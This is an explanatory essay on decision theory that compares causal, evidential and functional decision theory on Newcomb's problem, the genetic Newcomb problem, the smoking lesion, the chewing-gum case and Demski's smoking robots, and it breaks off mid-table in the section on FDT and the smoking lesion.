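# Updateless and functional decision theory on medical Newcomb problems

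## Newcomb's problem and its medical and genetic versions

The genetic Newcomb problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. Caspar Oesterheld posed it on the discussion forum LessWrong. An agent faces two boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Researchers have found that most people who two-box in problems of this kind carry a certain gene, and that people who one-box do not. A predictor, whom many writers call Omega, has already examined the agent's DNA and nothing else about her. If she lacks the gene, the predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If she has it, the opaque box is empty. The problem is whether she should one-box or two-box.

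The agent did not choose her genes, and the predictor finished before she began to deliberate, so her decision seems to make no difference to what is in the opaque box. But other people have faced such choices, and some may have reasoned exactly as she does. If that reasoning leads to two-boxing, the gene that disposes people to reason that way will appear among two-boxers, and researchers may find it there. If it leads to one-boxing, they will find some other gene, or none. This raises the question of whether her choice, as the conclusion of reasoning that many people share, can bear on what the predictor does.

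Four theories of rational choice bear on the question. Causal decision theory ranks acts by their expected effects, and evidential decision theory ranks them by how good it would be to learn that one had done them. The other two, functional and updateless decision theory, are newer. A functional decision theorist asks what her whole decision procedure should output, and an updateless one asks which policy would have looked best before she learned anything about her own situation. Oesterheld built his case from older ones on which these theories disagree.

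### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the original puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. It has the same boxes and sums as the genetic case, but the predictor forecasts the agent's choice itself, and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if it expects her to one-box. The predictor has a long record of being right. Nozick gave no figure for its accuracy; *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) sets it at 90%, and *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) at 99%. Nozick also specified that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to decide by flipping a coin.

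| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in either column. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxers receive $990,000 on average and two-boxers receive $11,000. Causal decision theorists favour two-boxing because it pays more in each column, while evidential decision theorists favour one-boxing because its average payoff is higher. Professional philosophers were still divided in a 2020 survey, with 39.0% favouring both boxes and 31.2% favouring the opaque box alone.

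### The smoking lesion and the chewing-gum case

In a medical Newcomb problem, a bodily condition causes both a tendency to act in a certain way and a good or bad outcome, but the act does not cause the outcome. Philosophers turned to such cases partly hoping to have firmer intuitions about them. According to the blog post *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, some have argued that medical cases are more realistic than Newcomb's problem and easier to judge.

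Nozick had already described such a case, which Schmidtz and Wright retell. Joe knows that his father is either Stu, who died of a heritable disease, or Tom, who did not. Stu's disease is correlated with an inherited inclination towards academic life. Joe would rather be an academic than an athlete, but he reasons that choosing athletics would make it less likely that he is Stu's son, and so less likely that he will fall ill. Nozick thought it would be wild to decide on that basis, since Joe's choice of career cannot change who his father is.

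The smoking lesion is the best-known example. Yudkowsky and Soares, who credit it to Brian Skyrms, use the same dollar amounts as in Newcomb's problem. In their imaginary world, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also causes fatal lung cancer in 99% of those who have it. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. The agent cannot tell whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. The payoff table above therefore applies here too, with "no cancer" replacing the full opaque box, "cancer" replacing the empty one, and smoking replacing two-boxing.

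Scholars often replace the lesion with a gene, following the statistician R. A. Fisher's hypothesis that a genetic defect might cause both smoking and cancer. The philosopher Reuben Stern calls his version "Big Tobacco's Dream". Eliezer Yudkowsky avoided the example because smoking does cause cancer. He cited psychological research on syllogisms, which found that people often follow common sense when it conflicts with the logic of a problem. Readers who know that smoking causes cancer may have trouble reasoning as though it did not.

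*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) uses an example about chewing gum. In a first study, 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10% of people who do not. This looks like a strong reason to give up gum. In a second study, researchers test their subjects for a gene called CGTA. Most gum-chewers turn out to have it, and the death rates are as follows.

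| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| CGTA present | 89% die | 99% die |
| CGTA absent | 8% die | 11% die |

Chewing gum lowers the death rate by ten percentage points among carriers and by three among everyone else. It helps because saliva from chewing kills the bacteria that form the abscesses, as a test-tube experiment shows. Chewers die more often overall only because so many of them are carriers. Yudkowsky suggests that natural selection gave carriers a taste for gum because it partly protects them.

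The two sets of figures are slightly inconsistent, because no mixture of 89% and 8% comes to 90%, and no mixture of 99% and 11% comes to 10%. The slip is harmless, since the figures are easy to fix. Suppose that 95% of chewers and 5% of abstainers carry CGTA. Then about 85% of chewers and 15% of abstainers die, although every individual has a better chance of survival with gum than without it. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

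### Common causes and causal graphs

In each medical case, the act and the misfortune are correlated because they share a cause. A causal graph can show this pattern. Each variable is a point, an arrow from X to Y means that X directly influences Y, and the absence of such an arrow means that it does not. If arrows run from one variable to two others, the first is a common cause of the other two, which will normally correlate even if neither affects the other.

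Yudkowsky has a deliberately silly illustration, a gene that makes people like grapes and also makes them burst into flames. Taking the population as a whole, grape-eaters catch fire more often than other people:

P(grapes and fire) > P(grapes) × P(fire).

Look only at people who have the gene, and the link disappears:

P(grapes and fire | gene) = P(grapes | gene) × P(fire | gene).

The same holds among people without the gene, so the gene "screens off" the grapes from the fire. If someone who does not know whether she has the gene finds herself eating grapes, that is bad news because it is evidence that she has it, but eating the grapes does not cause the fire.

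An act can also be evidence of something it does not cause in cases that don't involve disease. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, two players who think exactly alike must each decide, without contact, whether to cooperate. Each can infer from her own cooperation that the other cooperates, though she cannot cause the other to do so. *Realistic Newcomb Problems* mentions a dissenting view, held by Huw Price in 1992, that an agent who takes her choice as evidence about the opaque box must also believe that her choice causally affects it, even if the problem stipulates that it does not. Most of the literature accepts the stipulation.

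In Yudkowsky's graph of the chewing-gum case, arrows run from CGTA to both chewing and abscesses, producing the positive correlation between chewing and abscesses. A third arrow, from chewing to abscesses, represents the mild protection that gum gives.

In the genetic Newcomb problem, the gene influences the agent's choice. The predictor also reads the gene and fills the opaque box accordingly. The choice and the box's contents together determine how much money the agent gets. Oesterheld remarks that the predictor does little here except translate genes into money, so we may as well leave it out. If we leave out the opaque box for the same reason, the resulting graph has the same structure as the chewing-gum graph, with arrows from the gene to the choice, from the gene to the money, and from the choice to the money. The last arrow represents the extra $1,000.

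### Oesterheld's mapping

The correspondence, as Oesterheld sets it out, runs like this:

| Chewing-gum case | Genetic Newcomb problem |
|---|---|
| CGTA | The two-boxing gene |
| Chewing gum | Taking the $1,000 box as well |
| Fatal abscess | Empty opaque box |
| Not chewing | Taking only the opaque box |

The gum case differs slightly from Newcomb's problem. Gum helps by making an abscess slightly less likely, whereas the $1,000 is added to whatever the opaque box holds and doesn't change its contents. The smoking lesion is closer to Newcomb's problem in this respect, because the pleasure of smoking is also a separate good. In all three cases, though, the tempting act doesn't cause the large loss and leaves the agent a little better off whichever condition she has.

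The mapping also explains why writers on these problems sometimes say that a person who abstains from smoking or from gum "one-boxes". They mean that she gives up the small sure gain, and that the reason to do so is that abstaining would be good news about the large one. Yudkowsky and Soares pair the traditional options the same way, as "one-box and refrain" or "two-box and smoke". Some readers reasonably object to this usage. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the agent who does best one-boxes in Newcomb's problem but smokes in the medical one, and using a single word for one-boxing and refraining makes that combination sound inconsistent.

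Oesterheld drew the parallel because he suspected that his readers' answers were inconsistent. He presumed that most of them would one-box in the genetic case, but many of them held that one should smoke in the smoking lesion and chew gum in Yudkowsky's case. If the graphs match, those answers need reconciling, and the only difference he could find between the problems was some further intuition that the classic medical stories leave unstated. The forum post *Did EDT get it right all along?*, which discusses his case under the name "Two-Boxing Gene", also treats it as an attempt to turn Newcomb's problem into a medical one while keeping the intuitive appeal of one-boxing.

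Newcomb's original problem can have much the same graph, so matching graphs do not settle the matter. Yudkowsky draws it with the agent's state of mind at seven in the morning as the common cause. The predictor observes that state and either fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, and the same state leads to the agent's choice at eight. Replacing the state of mind with a gene gives Oesterheld's case. In 1969, Nozick challenged one-boxers who would take the tempting act in the medical cases to explain what makes Newcomb's problem different. An answer has to come from something the graph leaves out, such as what kind of thing the common cause is and how it came to have its influence.

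### What the genetic problem leaves open

Oesterheld gives little detail on either point, but his statistics do imply that every carrier in the study two-boxed, since no one-boxer has the gene. The converse fails, because only "most" two-boxers are carriers. In a study of 1,000 people, for example, 500 might one-box and 500 two-box, with 400 of the two-boxers carrying the gene. If all of them then play for money against the predictor and choose as before, each one-boxer gets $1,000,000 and the two-boxers average $201,000. But the 100 two-boxers who lack the gene get $1,001,000 each, more than any one-boxer. The chewing-gum table shows the same reversal, but Yudkowsky's researchers had observed carriers who abstained from gum. Oesterheld's study includes no carriers who one-boxed, so the figures don't show what happens to such a person.

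The gene might be correlated with two-boxing for several reasons. It might compel a carrier to take both boxes whatever she has concluded. It might make her want a sure $1,000 more. Or it might affect how she reasons, so that carriers tend to find the argument for two-boxing convincing. *Did EDT get it right all along?* discusses how lesions and genes in general might influence a decision, and distinguishes influences on the agent's decision theory, preferences and information. For the smoking lesion, an influence on preferences seems most plausible. Nozick had noticed a related problem with his own example. Joe's preference for academic life should be as strong a sign of Stu's disease as his choosing it, in which case the choice adds no evidence. Nozick wrote in a note that for the case to work as intended, the inherited tendency would have to be a tendency to *decide* in a certain way,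 one that nobody could infer from the person's preferences. He was not sure that the details could be made coherent.

A thought experiment can simply stipulate that the correlation between gene and choice applies to the agent. In the forum essay *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, an infallible predictor announces that everyone who presses button A carries a gene for living to 100, and that everyone who presses button B carries a gene that leads on average to death from cancer at 40. The essay favors pressing A and treats the game as Newcomb's problem with "gene" in place of "box". Oesterheld's agent has only a study. As the same essay points out, how well a study predicts her case depends on how accurately it describes its subjects and how closely they resemble someone who acts knowing the results. A gene that works by compulsion may have a strong effect on what other people did but very little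 on an agent who is calmly thinking the problem through. If the gene instead produces a way of reasoning, the correlation depends on where that reasoning leads.

The description also doesn't specify how the predictor chose this gene. The predictor may have planned to check it all along, whatever any study found. It may have drawn a gene at random from a list of all human genes, and the agent happens to live in a world where it drew one correlated with two-boxing. Or it may have searched the statistics for the gene that best distinguished two-boxers, in which case people's choices are part of the reason it checks this gene and not another.

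## What causal and evidential decision theory say

Under both theories, an agent calculates the expected value of each act by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The theories differ in which probabilities she should use. To compare them, we ignore for now how the predictor came to check this particular gene, and assume that the correlation in the study holds for the agent too.

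### Conditioning and intervening

Write V for the amount the agent ends up with. A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act with the highest value of

E(V | act),

which is the payoff she would expect on learning that she had performed it. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the highest value of

E(V | do(act)),

which is the payoff she would expect if her act were fixed from outside and everything it does not cause stayed the same. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, writes both as the same weighted sum with different weights. In EDT the weights measure how strongly the act indicates each outcome, and in CDT they measure how far the agent thinks she can bring it about.

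The two quantities can differ even in everyday cases. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who may pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we learn that she took the $1, we should suspect she had a good reason, such as a strange man nearby who is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she took the $100, then taking the $1 instead would have left her $99 poorer.

The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and describes an operation on a causal graph. In the genetic Newcomb problem, one arrow runs from the gene to the act and another from the gene to the opaque box. The probabilities therefore split into three factors:

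P(gene, act, box) = P(gene) × P(act | gene) × P(box | gene).

Someone who learns that the agent two-boxed keeps all three factors. She reasons backwards from the act to the gene, using the middle factor, and then forwards from the gene to the box. To calculate do(two-box), she instead cuts the arrow from the gene into the act, which removes the middle factor. She then sets the act to two-boxing and recalculates only what the act causes. The gene keeps the probability it had before, so

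P(full | two-box) = P(no gene | two-box), but

P(full | do(two-box)) = P(no gene).

Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, performs the same surgery on a graph in which a gene causes both smoking and cancer, and warns that the notation is misleading. The term do(act) is an instruction to alter the model, but it looks like another event that the agent could learn about, such as somebody forcing her to act.

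*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) states the difference without graphs. For any factor K that the act does not influence, such as the gene here, an evidentialist uses P(K | act) and a causalist uses P(K).

### The genetic problem in numbers

In Oesterheld's study no one-boxer has the gene, while only most two-boxers do. A symmetrical version is easier to calculate with, so suppose that 99% of two-boxers and 1% of one-boxers carry it. The evidential values are then:

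One-box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-box: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An evidentialist therefore one-boxes, as she does in Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor. Whether the predictor forecast her choice or read her DNA doesn't affect this calculation, as long as the conditional probabilities are the same.

For the causal values, let g be the probability that the agent gave to having the gene before she considered her act:

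One-box: (1 − g) × $1,000,000

Two-box: (1 − g) × $1,001,000 + g × $1,000 = (1 − g) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

| Prior probability of the gene | One-box | Two-box |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 99% | $10,000 | $11,000 |

A causalist two-boxes whatever the prior, because two-boxing is worth $1,000 more in every row. The prior does greatly affect how much she expects to win.

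An evidentialist will give up the $1,000 for a much weaker correlation than 99%. Let p be the probability that the opaque box is full given one-boxing, and q the probability that it is full given two-boxing. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p to her, and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000. She one-boxes if

p − q > 0.001.

If the gene predicts one-boxing and two-boxing equally well, an evidentialist one-boxes as long as it is right more than 50.05% of the time. The threshold is similarly low in the smoking lesion problem. The lesion raises the risk of cancer by 98 percentage points, so an evidentialist refrains if the lesion is over 0.102 percentage points more likely if she smokes than if she doesn't. Because the stakes are so unequal, a correlation too weak for most studies to detect would change her choice.

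The evidential rule also leaves E(V | act) undefined when the agent is certain that she will not perform the act, because she cannot condition on something to which she gives probability zero. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an evidentialist who begins certain that she will two-box has nothing to compare two-boxing with, and so two-boxes.

### The charge of managing the news

David Lewis, a leading causal decision theorist, complained in 1981 that EDT recommends an irrational policy of managing the news. Applied to the genetic problem, the complaint becomes an argument for two-boxing:

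1. The agent's choice has no effect on her genes or on what the predictor has already put in the opaque box.
2. Whether or not she has the gene, she ends up $1,000 poorer if she one-boxes than if she two-boxes.
3. So one-boxing has nothing in its favour except that it would be evidence that she lacks the gene.
4. Evidence about something that an act cannot change is no reason to perform the act.
5. So she should two-box.

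The first two premises are part of the problem's description, and the third follows from them. An evidentialist has to reject the fourth, which is uncomfortable in the medical cases. A smoker who gives up a harmless pleasure to get better evidence about her arteries seems to be looking after her state of mind and neglecting her interests, since quitting doesn't change her arteries.

Even so, the fourth premise is close to being a statement of CDT. Isaacs and Levinstein observe that treating an act as evidence about its own causes can seem strange in one mood and natural in another. To know how well off she will be if she one-boxes, the agent should consider only the possibilities in which she one-boxes, and in those the box is probably full. Isaacs and Levinstein also deny that one-boxing must be news management, because a functional decision theorist one-boxes in Newcomb's problem for a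 different reason.

### Which comparison counts

Evidentialists reply that people who one-box end up richer, an argument known as "Why ain'cha rich?" The table shows how 2,000 players fare if half take each option and the 99% correlation holds.

| | One-box | Two-box |
|---|---|---|
| No gene, box full | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $1,001,000 |
| Gene, box empty | 10 people get $0 | 990 people get $1,000 |

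Evidentialists compare the averages of the two columns, while causalists compare people in the same row. Isaacs and Levinstein give the causalist's answer, which is that evidentialists tend to walk into better rooms, but causalists do better in any given room. Lewis thought the dispute could go no further. In passages that Price quotes, he calls it a "standoff" and says two-boxers can consistently hold that one-boxers being "richly pre-rewarded" proves nothing.

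In the smoking lesion, though, the evidentialist's reply is weaker than it looks, because comparing people by how they act can give a different result from comparing them by which theory they follow. Suppose that half of 1,000 evidentialists and half of 1,000 causalists have the lesion, and that all the evidentialists refrain and all the causalists smoke. On the previous section's figures, half of each group escapes cancer, so the evidentialists average $500,000 and the causalists $501,000. Abstainers do better in the general population because fewer of them have the lesion, but adopting EDT does not make anyone less likely to have it. In the genetic problem, the result depends on whether the gene affects which theory people adopt.

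Isaacs and Levinstein look for a case in which evidentialists cannot give the reply. John's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. He then goes through two rounds, with his memory erased in between. In each round a light flashes red or green. The probability of red is 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that the light is red in any later round. He is certain that he will make the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees red and does not know which round it is.

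If John is someone who does not pay, the red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he is someone who pays, he may already have rigged the light he sees, so red is weaker evidence of tails. How much weaker depends on disputed questions about how to reason when one does not know what time it is. To avoid these questions, the example includes a second coin toss that makes one round's light bright and the other's dim. The chance of torture given that he pays is then about 86.7%. If John dreads torture enough, EDT requires him to pay.

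But paying has no effect on the coin. People who pay are tortured just as often as people who don't, and the only difference is that they see more red lights. The authors conclude that Lewis's charge against EDT was right, although Newcomb's problem did not show it. Their case supports the charge better than the smoking lesion does, since evidentialists have a well-developed way of avoiding the unwelcome verdict about smoking.

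### The tickle defence

Ellery Eells argued in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982) that an evidentialist who applies her theory properly makes the same choices as a causalist, and so will not abstain.

The argument starts from the assumption that the gene gets people to smoke by giving them a desire to smoke, which they can feel and which is called the "tickle". *Realistic Newcomb Problems* calls this argument the standard response to the smoking lesion and reports that the philosopher Arif Ahmed endorses it. Nozick had noticed that Joe's preferences might reveal his parentage, and Eells used the same observation to defend EDT.

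Let T be the inclination that the agent notices in herself. If the gene affects her act only through T, then

P(gene | act, T) = P(gene | T).

Once she knows about T, her act tells her nothing more about the gene, so T screens off the gene from the act.

In an invented example of the genetic Newcomb problem, 1,000 of 2,000 people carry the gene. Of the carriers, 900 feel a pull towards the extra $1,000, compared with 100 of the non-carriers. Among both carriers and non-carriers, 80% of those who feel the pull two-box, and 10% of those who don't feel it do.

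| | Two-boxers | Share with gene | One-boxers | Share with gene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 900 | 81% | 1,100 | 25% |
| People who feel the pull | 800 | 90% | 200 | 90% |
| People who do not | 100 | 10% | 900 | 10% |

An evidentialist who looks only at the top row values one-boxing at about $755,000 and two-boxing at about $190,000. If she notices that she feels the pull, she should use the second row, where one-boxing is worth $100,000 and two-boxing $101,000. If she notices that she does not feel it, the figures are $900,000 and $901,000. In either case she two-boxes, because any bad news came with the pull itself and one-boxing would not undo it.

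The defence fails if the gene also influences the choice in a way she cannot detect. Suppose that among people who feel the pull, 85% of carriers two-box but only 40% of non-carriers do. Then 95% of the two-boxers in this group have the gene, compared with 69% of the one-boxers. The evidentialist expects about $308,000 from one-boxing and about $51,000 from two-boxing, so she one-boxes even though she knows that she feels the pull.

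A far smaller leftover influence would be enough. If 80.2% of the carriers who feel the pull two-box, and 80% of the non-carriers who feel it, the chance of a full box is about 0.0011 higher given one-boxing, which is just over the threshold. With payoffs of $1,000 and $1,000,000, then, the inclination has to screen off the gene almost perfectly. Even if people usually know what they want, this knowledge may not reduce the correlation to a tenth of a percentage point.

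*Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* discusses Bas van Fraassen's case of two prisoners who must each decide whether to inform on the other. Each thinks he might slip and do the opposite of what he chose, and that his tendency to slip is correlated with the other's. Self-knowledge is not enough to screen off this correlation, because a slip does not come from the prisoner's beliefs, desires or deliberation. The paper accepts that no human agent carries out every choice perfectly.

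A gene might also affect a person's choice through her reasoning, without causing a craving she could notice. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* examines Eells's answer to this problem. A rational agent who applies EDT calculates the value of each act and begins to lean towards one. If she monitors her deliberation, she can observe that leaning and treat it as the tickle. If carriers tend to find the argument for two-boxing convincing, she learns what there is to learn about her gene when the argument convinces her, before she touches either box.

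Some philosophers argue that deliberation does not settle down in this way, using mathematical models of an agent who revises her inclinations step by step. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that on an adequate understanding of rational deliberation the correlation does break down, though he describes his proposal as modest. Eells's original defence assumed that the two effects of the common cause are independent of each other once one knows whether the cause is present. Eells and Sober's *Common Causes and Decision Theory* drops this assumption and relies on assumptions about rational deliberation instead of assumptions about causes.

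### The cost in Newcomb's problem

If the tickle defence works, it may also make EDT recommend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, where EDT is usually thought to recommend one-boxing. The predictor's forecast and the agent's choice both come from her state of mind, which she may be able to observe. If her observations T screen off the forecast from her choice, then P(full | one-box, T) = P(full | two-box, T), and an evidentialist takes both boxes. Eells accepted this conclusion. Isaacs and Levinstein report that he denied that EDT recommends one-boxing even in the original problem.

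Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about Richard Jeffrey's ratification procedure, in which an agent looks for an act that she would still prefer if she supposed she had decided on it. They suggest that both procedures can be understood as ways of reducing the probability of one-boxing to zero.

The tickle defence may lead followers of EDT to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as well as to smoke in the smoking lesion. This is no drawback for someone who thinks both choices are right. But many people find EDT attractive precisely because its followers leave Newcomb's problem with $1,000,000. These people have to give up a harmless pleasure in the smoking lesion if they reject the tickle defence, and may lose the million if they accept it.

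They could coherently avoid this problem if the inclination screened off the lesion but not the forecast. A lesion that causes a craving may have no further effect once the agent feels the craving, whereas a good enough predictor could foresee her whole deliberation, including any late change of mind. If the forecast is 99% accurate even among people who notice a strong pull towards the extra $1,000, EDT still recommends that they one-box. Isaacs and Levinstein consider it unclear whether the defence applies to Newcomb's problem. The usual description doesn't settle this, because it gives the predictor's overall accuracy, not its accuracy among people with a particular state of mind.

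Price favors a similar division. He would one-box in the most "supernatural" versions of Newcomb's problem and side with the causalists in more realistic cases, because he thinks the relevant probabilities are those an agent assigns from her own point of view as she deliberates.

The genetic problem is hard to place on either side of this line. The predictor has read her DNA but cannot follow her thoughts, so the problem resembles the lesion case. Yet the gene may influence the outcome of her deliberation. *Did EDT get it right all along?* holds that an agent loses the "evidential power" of her act once she has observed her own preferences, but should use that power while she has it.

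### Demski's smoking robots

In the forum post *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Abram Demski looks for a version of the medical case to which the tickle defence does not apply. (To "steelman" an argument is to build the best possible version of it.) Demski considers the classic smoking lesion problem ill-posed. We are to suppose that people with the lesion are more likely to smoke, but evidentialists who know about the lesion do not smoke whether they have it or not, so the correlation that was supposed to stop them from smoking does not exist among them.

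His replacement involves two kinds of robot, produced in equal numbers. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10, and the others value it at −1 because of the expense. Every robot values its own destruction at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes.

| | Destroyed | Spared |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | +10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
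| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot abstains | −100 | 0 |

The robots know all this, but they do not know which kind they are. One part of each robot holds its beliefs about the world, which include nothing about its own preferences. Another part combines those beliefs with the preferences to calculate the value of each act. The first part cannot observe the second at work, so the robot feels no tickle and can learn its preferences only from its actions.

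A smoke-lover that follows CDT assigns a 50% probability to being destroyed, whether or not it smokes. Smoking has an expected utility of −40 and abstaining −50, so it smokes.

EDT's recommendation depends on what the other robots do. Demski assumes that every robot has a tiny probability of smoking at random. If all the smoke-lovers smoked and the others almost never did, smoking would be a nearly certain sign of destruction, worth about −90, while abstaining would be worth about 0, so smoke-lovers would abstain. But if smoke-lovers smoked no more often than the others, smoking would be no evidence of destruction. Smoking would then be worth −40 and abstaining −50, so they would smoke.

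The balance lies between the two. According to a formula that a commenter on the post derived, smoke-lovers smoke 1.5 times as often as the other robots when the two kinds are equally common. A robot that smokes then has a 60% chance of being a smoke-lover, and smoking is worth 0.6 × (−90) + 0.4 × 10 = −50, almost exactly as much as abstaining. Smoke-lovers therefore hardly ever smoke. The hunter destroys them all whether or not they smoke, so nearly all of them give up 10 units of value and gain nothing. Demski adds that choosing a policy in advance would not help, because the robots have no useful state of greater ignorance from which to choose it.

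He admits that this is a bad way to design an agent, and that the result may depend on the kind of self-ignorance he chose. Another commenter used the same kind of robot to argue against CDT. In this version, the robots do not mind being destroyed. A smoke-lover that smokes gets 10 if the hunter destroys it, but if it survives, it falls ill and gets −90. The other robots get −100 from smoking whether or not they are destroyed, and every robot gets 0 from abstaining.

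Only a smoke-lover would choose to smoke, so a smoke-lover that follows EDT can infer from its own smoking that it is one and that the hunter will destroy it. It smokes and gains 10. A smoke-lover that follows CDT still gives itself an even chance of survival, calculates 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, and abstains.

The commenter blames an inconsistency in the robots' calculations. A smoke-lover allows that it might be the other kind of robot, but still values the outcomes in that case as a smoke-lover would. If it used the other kind's values there, its act would no longer give it this indirect information about its own preferences. If this is right, Demski's case shows a fault in how the robots combine their beliefs with their values, and much less clearly a fault in EDT.

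Another reply in defense of the CDT robot's caution is a story about a magic sword that benefits good people and gives evil people an endless itch. Someone who cannot tell whether she is good or evil, and who thinks evil people are common, is sensible to leave the sword alone. A human might take a warm feeling at the thought of wielding it as a sign that she is good, but the robots have no such feeling to go on.

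## Functional decision theory and the difference between a predictor and a lesion

Unless the tickle defence succeeds, an evidentialist one-boxes in Newcomb's problem and refrains from smoking in the smoking lesion problem, while a causalist two-boxes and smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares designed functional decision theory (FDT) to recommend one-boxing and smoking, the combination they think leads to the best outcomes. They argue that the predictor's forecast depends on how the agent decides and that the lesion does not. By dependence they mean something other than ordinary causation or mere correlation.

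### Subjunctive dependence

If two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe each compute 6288 + 1048, anyone who sees one display 7336 can be almost certain that the other does too. Neither calculator affects the other. They agree because they compute the same function on the same inputs. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on that function.

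Matching alone does not make one thing depend on another. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours match just as their answers do. But if the owner in Paris had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

Causal dependence counts as a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe copies down whatever the Paris calculator displays, what she writes depends on the result both causally and subjunctively. But two systems can depend on the same function with no causal link between them. A sceptic might attribute the matching outputs of calculators on Earth to their partly shared history. That could hardly explain why calculators at opposite ends of the universe, whose makers had discovered arithmetic independently, would also display the same sum.

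A predictor can stand in this relation to an agent even if its workings are nothing like hers. It needs an accurate representation of how she decides, such as a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. An imperfect representation weakens the relation without removing it, just as one calculator's output is still good evidence of the other's even though a cosmic ray might corrupt a digit. Levinstein and Soares (2020) base FDT on the same relation in *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

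### The rule

An FDT agent considers what would follow if her decision procedure gave a different output, whereas a causalist considers what would follow if she performed a different act. Yudkowsky stated the idea earlier in a forum post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. In timeless decision theory, the forerunner of FDT, the agent chooses as if she controlled the result of an abstract computation.

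Let P be the agent's beliefs, G a graph of what depends on what, and x whatever she has observed. She performs the act a that has the highest value of

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

The corresponding expression for CDT is E(V | do(act = a)). Both expressions involve the same kind of intervention on a graph, but on different variables. A causalist intervenes on the variable for her bodily act. An FDT agent's graph has a further variable for the output of her decision procedure on these inputs. She sets that variable to a and recalculates everything that depends on it, including her act and possibly somebody's prediction of it.

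Her graph therefore contains mathematical facts alongside physical ones. It might have a variable for the value of 6288 + 1048, with nearly all its probability on 7336. The variable for her own output refers to the calculation she is doing, but this circularity is harmless because she can have a variable for the output without knowing its value, and a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to construct a description that contains itself. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of the rule in which she chooses a whole policy, though both versions give the same answers in Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion.

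### FDT in Newcomb's problem

In an FDT agent's graph of Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the output of her decision procedure to both her act and the prediction, which determines what is in the opaque box. Setting the output to "one-box" gives the box a 99% chance of being full, and setting it to "two-box" gives the box a 1% chance. One-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so she one-boxes. An evidentialist gets the same two figures (the paper misprints her figure for one-boxing as $999,000), but she would also get them if the box's contents were merely correlated with her choice for some unrelated reason.

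An FDT agent who follows this reasoning knows that she will one-box, so she is 99% sure the box is full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she should still leave the other $1,000, because when she imagines taking both boxes, she has to imagine her procedure giving the output "two-box", and a predictor who is good at working out that output would probably have left the box empty. She does not think any signal travels back in time.

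Causalists compare the two acts while holding the contents of the box fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares liken this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 while 6288 + 1048 is still 7336. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a journal and published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*, finds the causalist's comparison perfectly natural. If the box is in fact empty and the predictor has been wrong before, most people would say that if you took only that box, you would get an empty box. He allows that another reading may become available if the predictor is highly reliable. He advises FDT's defenders to stop talking about what would happen if the agent acted differently, and to talk only about what would happen if FDT gave a different output. FDT's formula already has that form, so this objection damages Yudkowsky and Soares's criticism of causalists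 more than it damages FDT itself.

### FDT in the smoking lesion

A causal decision theorist can use the same graph for Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, changing only the labels. An FDT agent needs a different graph for each, because the prediction depends on her decision procedure and cancer does not.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with the agent's preferences. In their version of the problem, the lesion makes people love smoking, so smoking is worth $1,000 to someone with the lesion and −$1 to someone without it. An agent's decision procedure depends partly on her preferences, so one procedure determines her act if she has the lesion and a different one does if she lacks it. She cannot tell by introspection which one she is running.

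Suppose an agent has the lesion but does not know it. Let p be the probability she assigns to having it, and q the probability she assigns to the other procedure's output being "smoke". She sets the smoke-lovers' output first to "smoke" and then to "refrain". No arrow runs from that output to the lesion, so p is the same in both cases. People with the lesion have a 1% chance of avoiding cancer, which is worth $10,000, and people without it have a 99% chance, which is worth $990,000.

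| Smoke-lovers' output | Lesion (probability p) | No lesion (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | $10,000 + $1,000 | $990,000 + q × $1,000 |
| Refrain | $10,000 | $990,000 + q × $1,000 |

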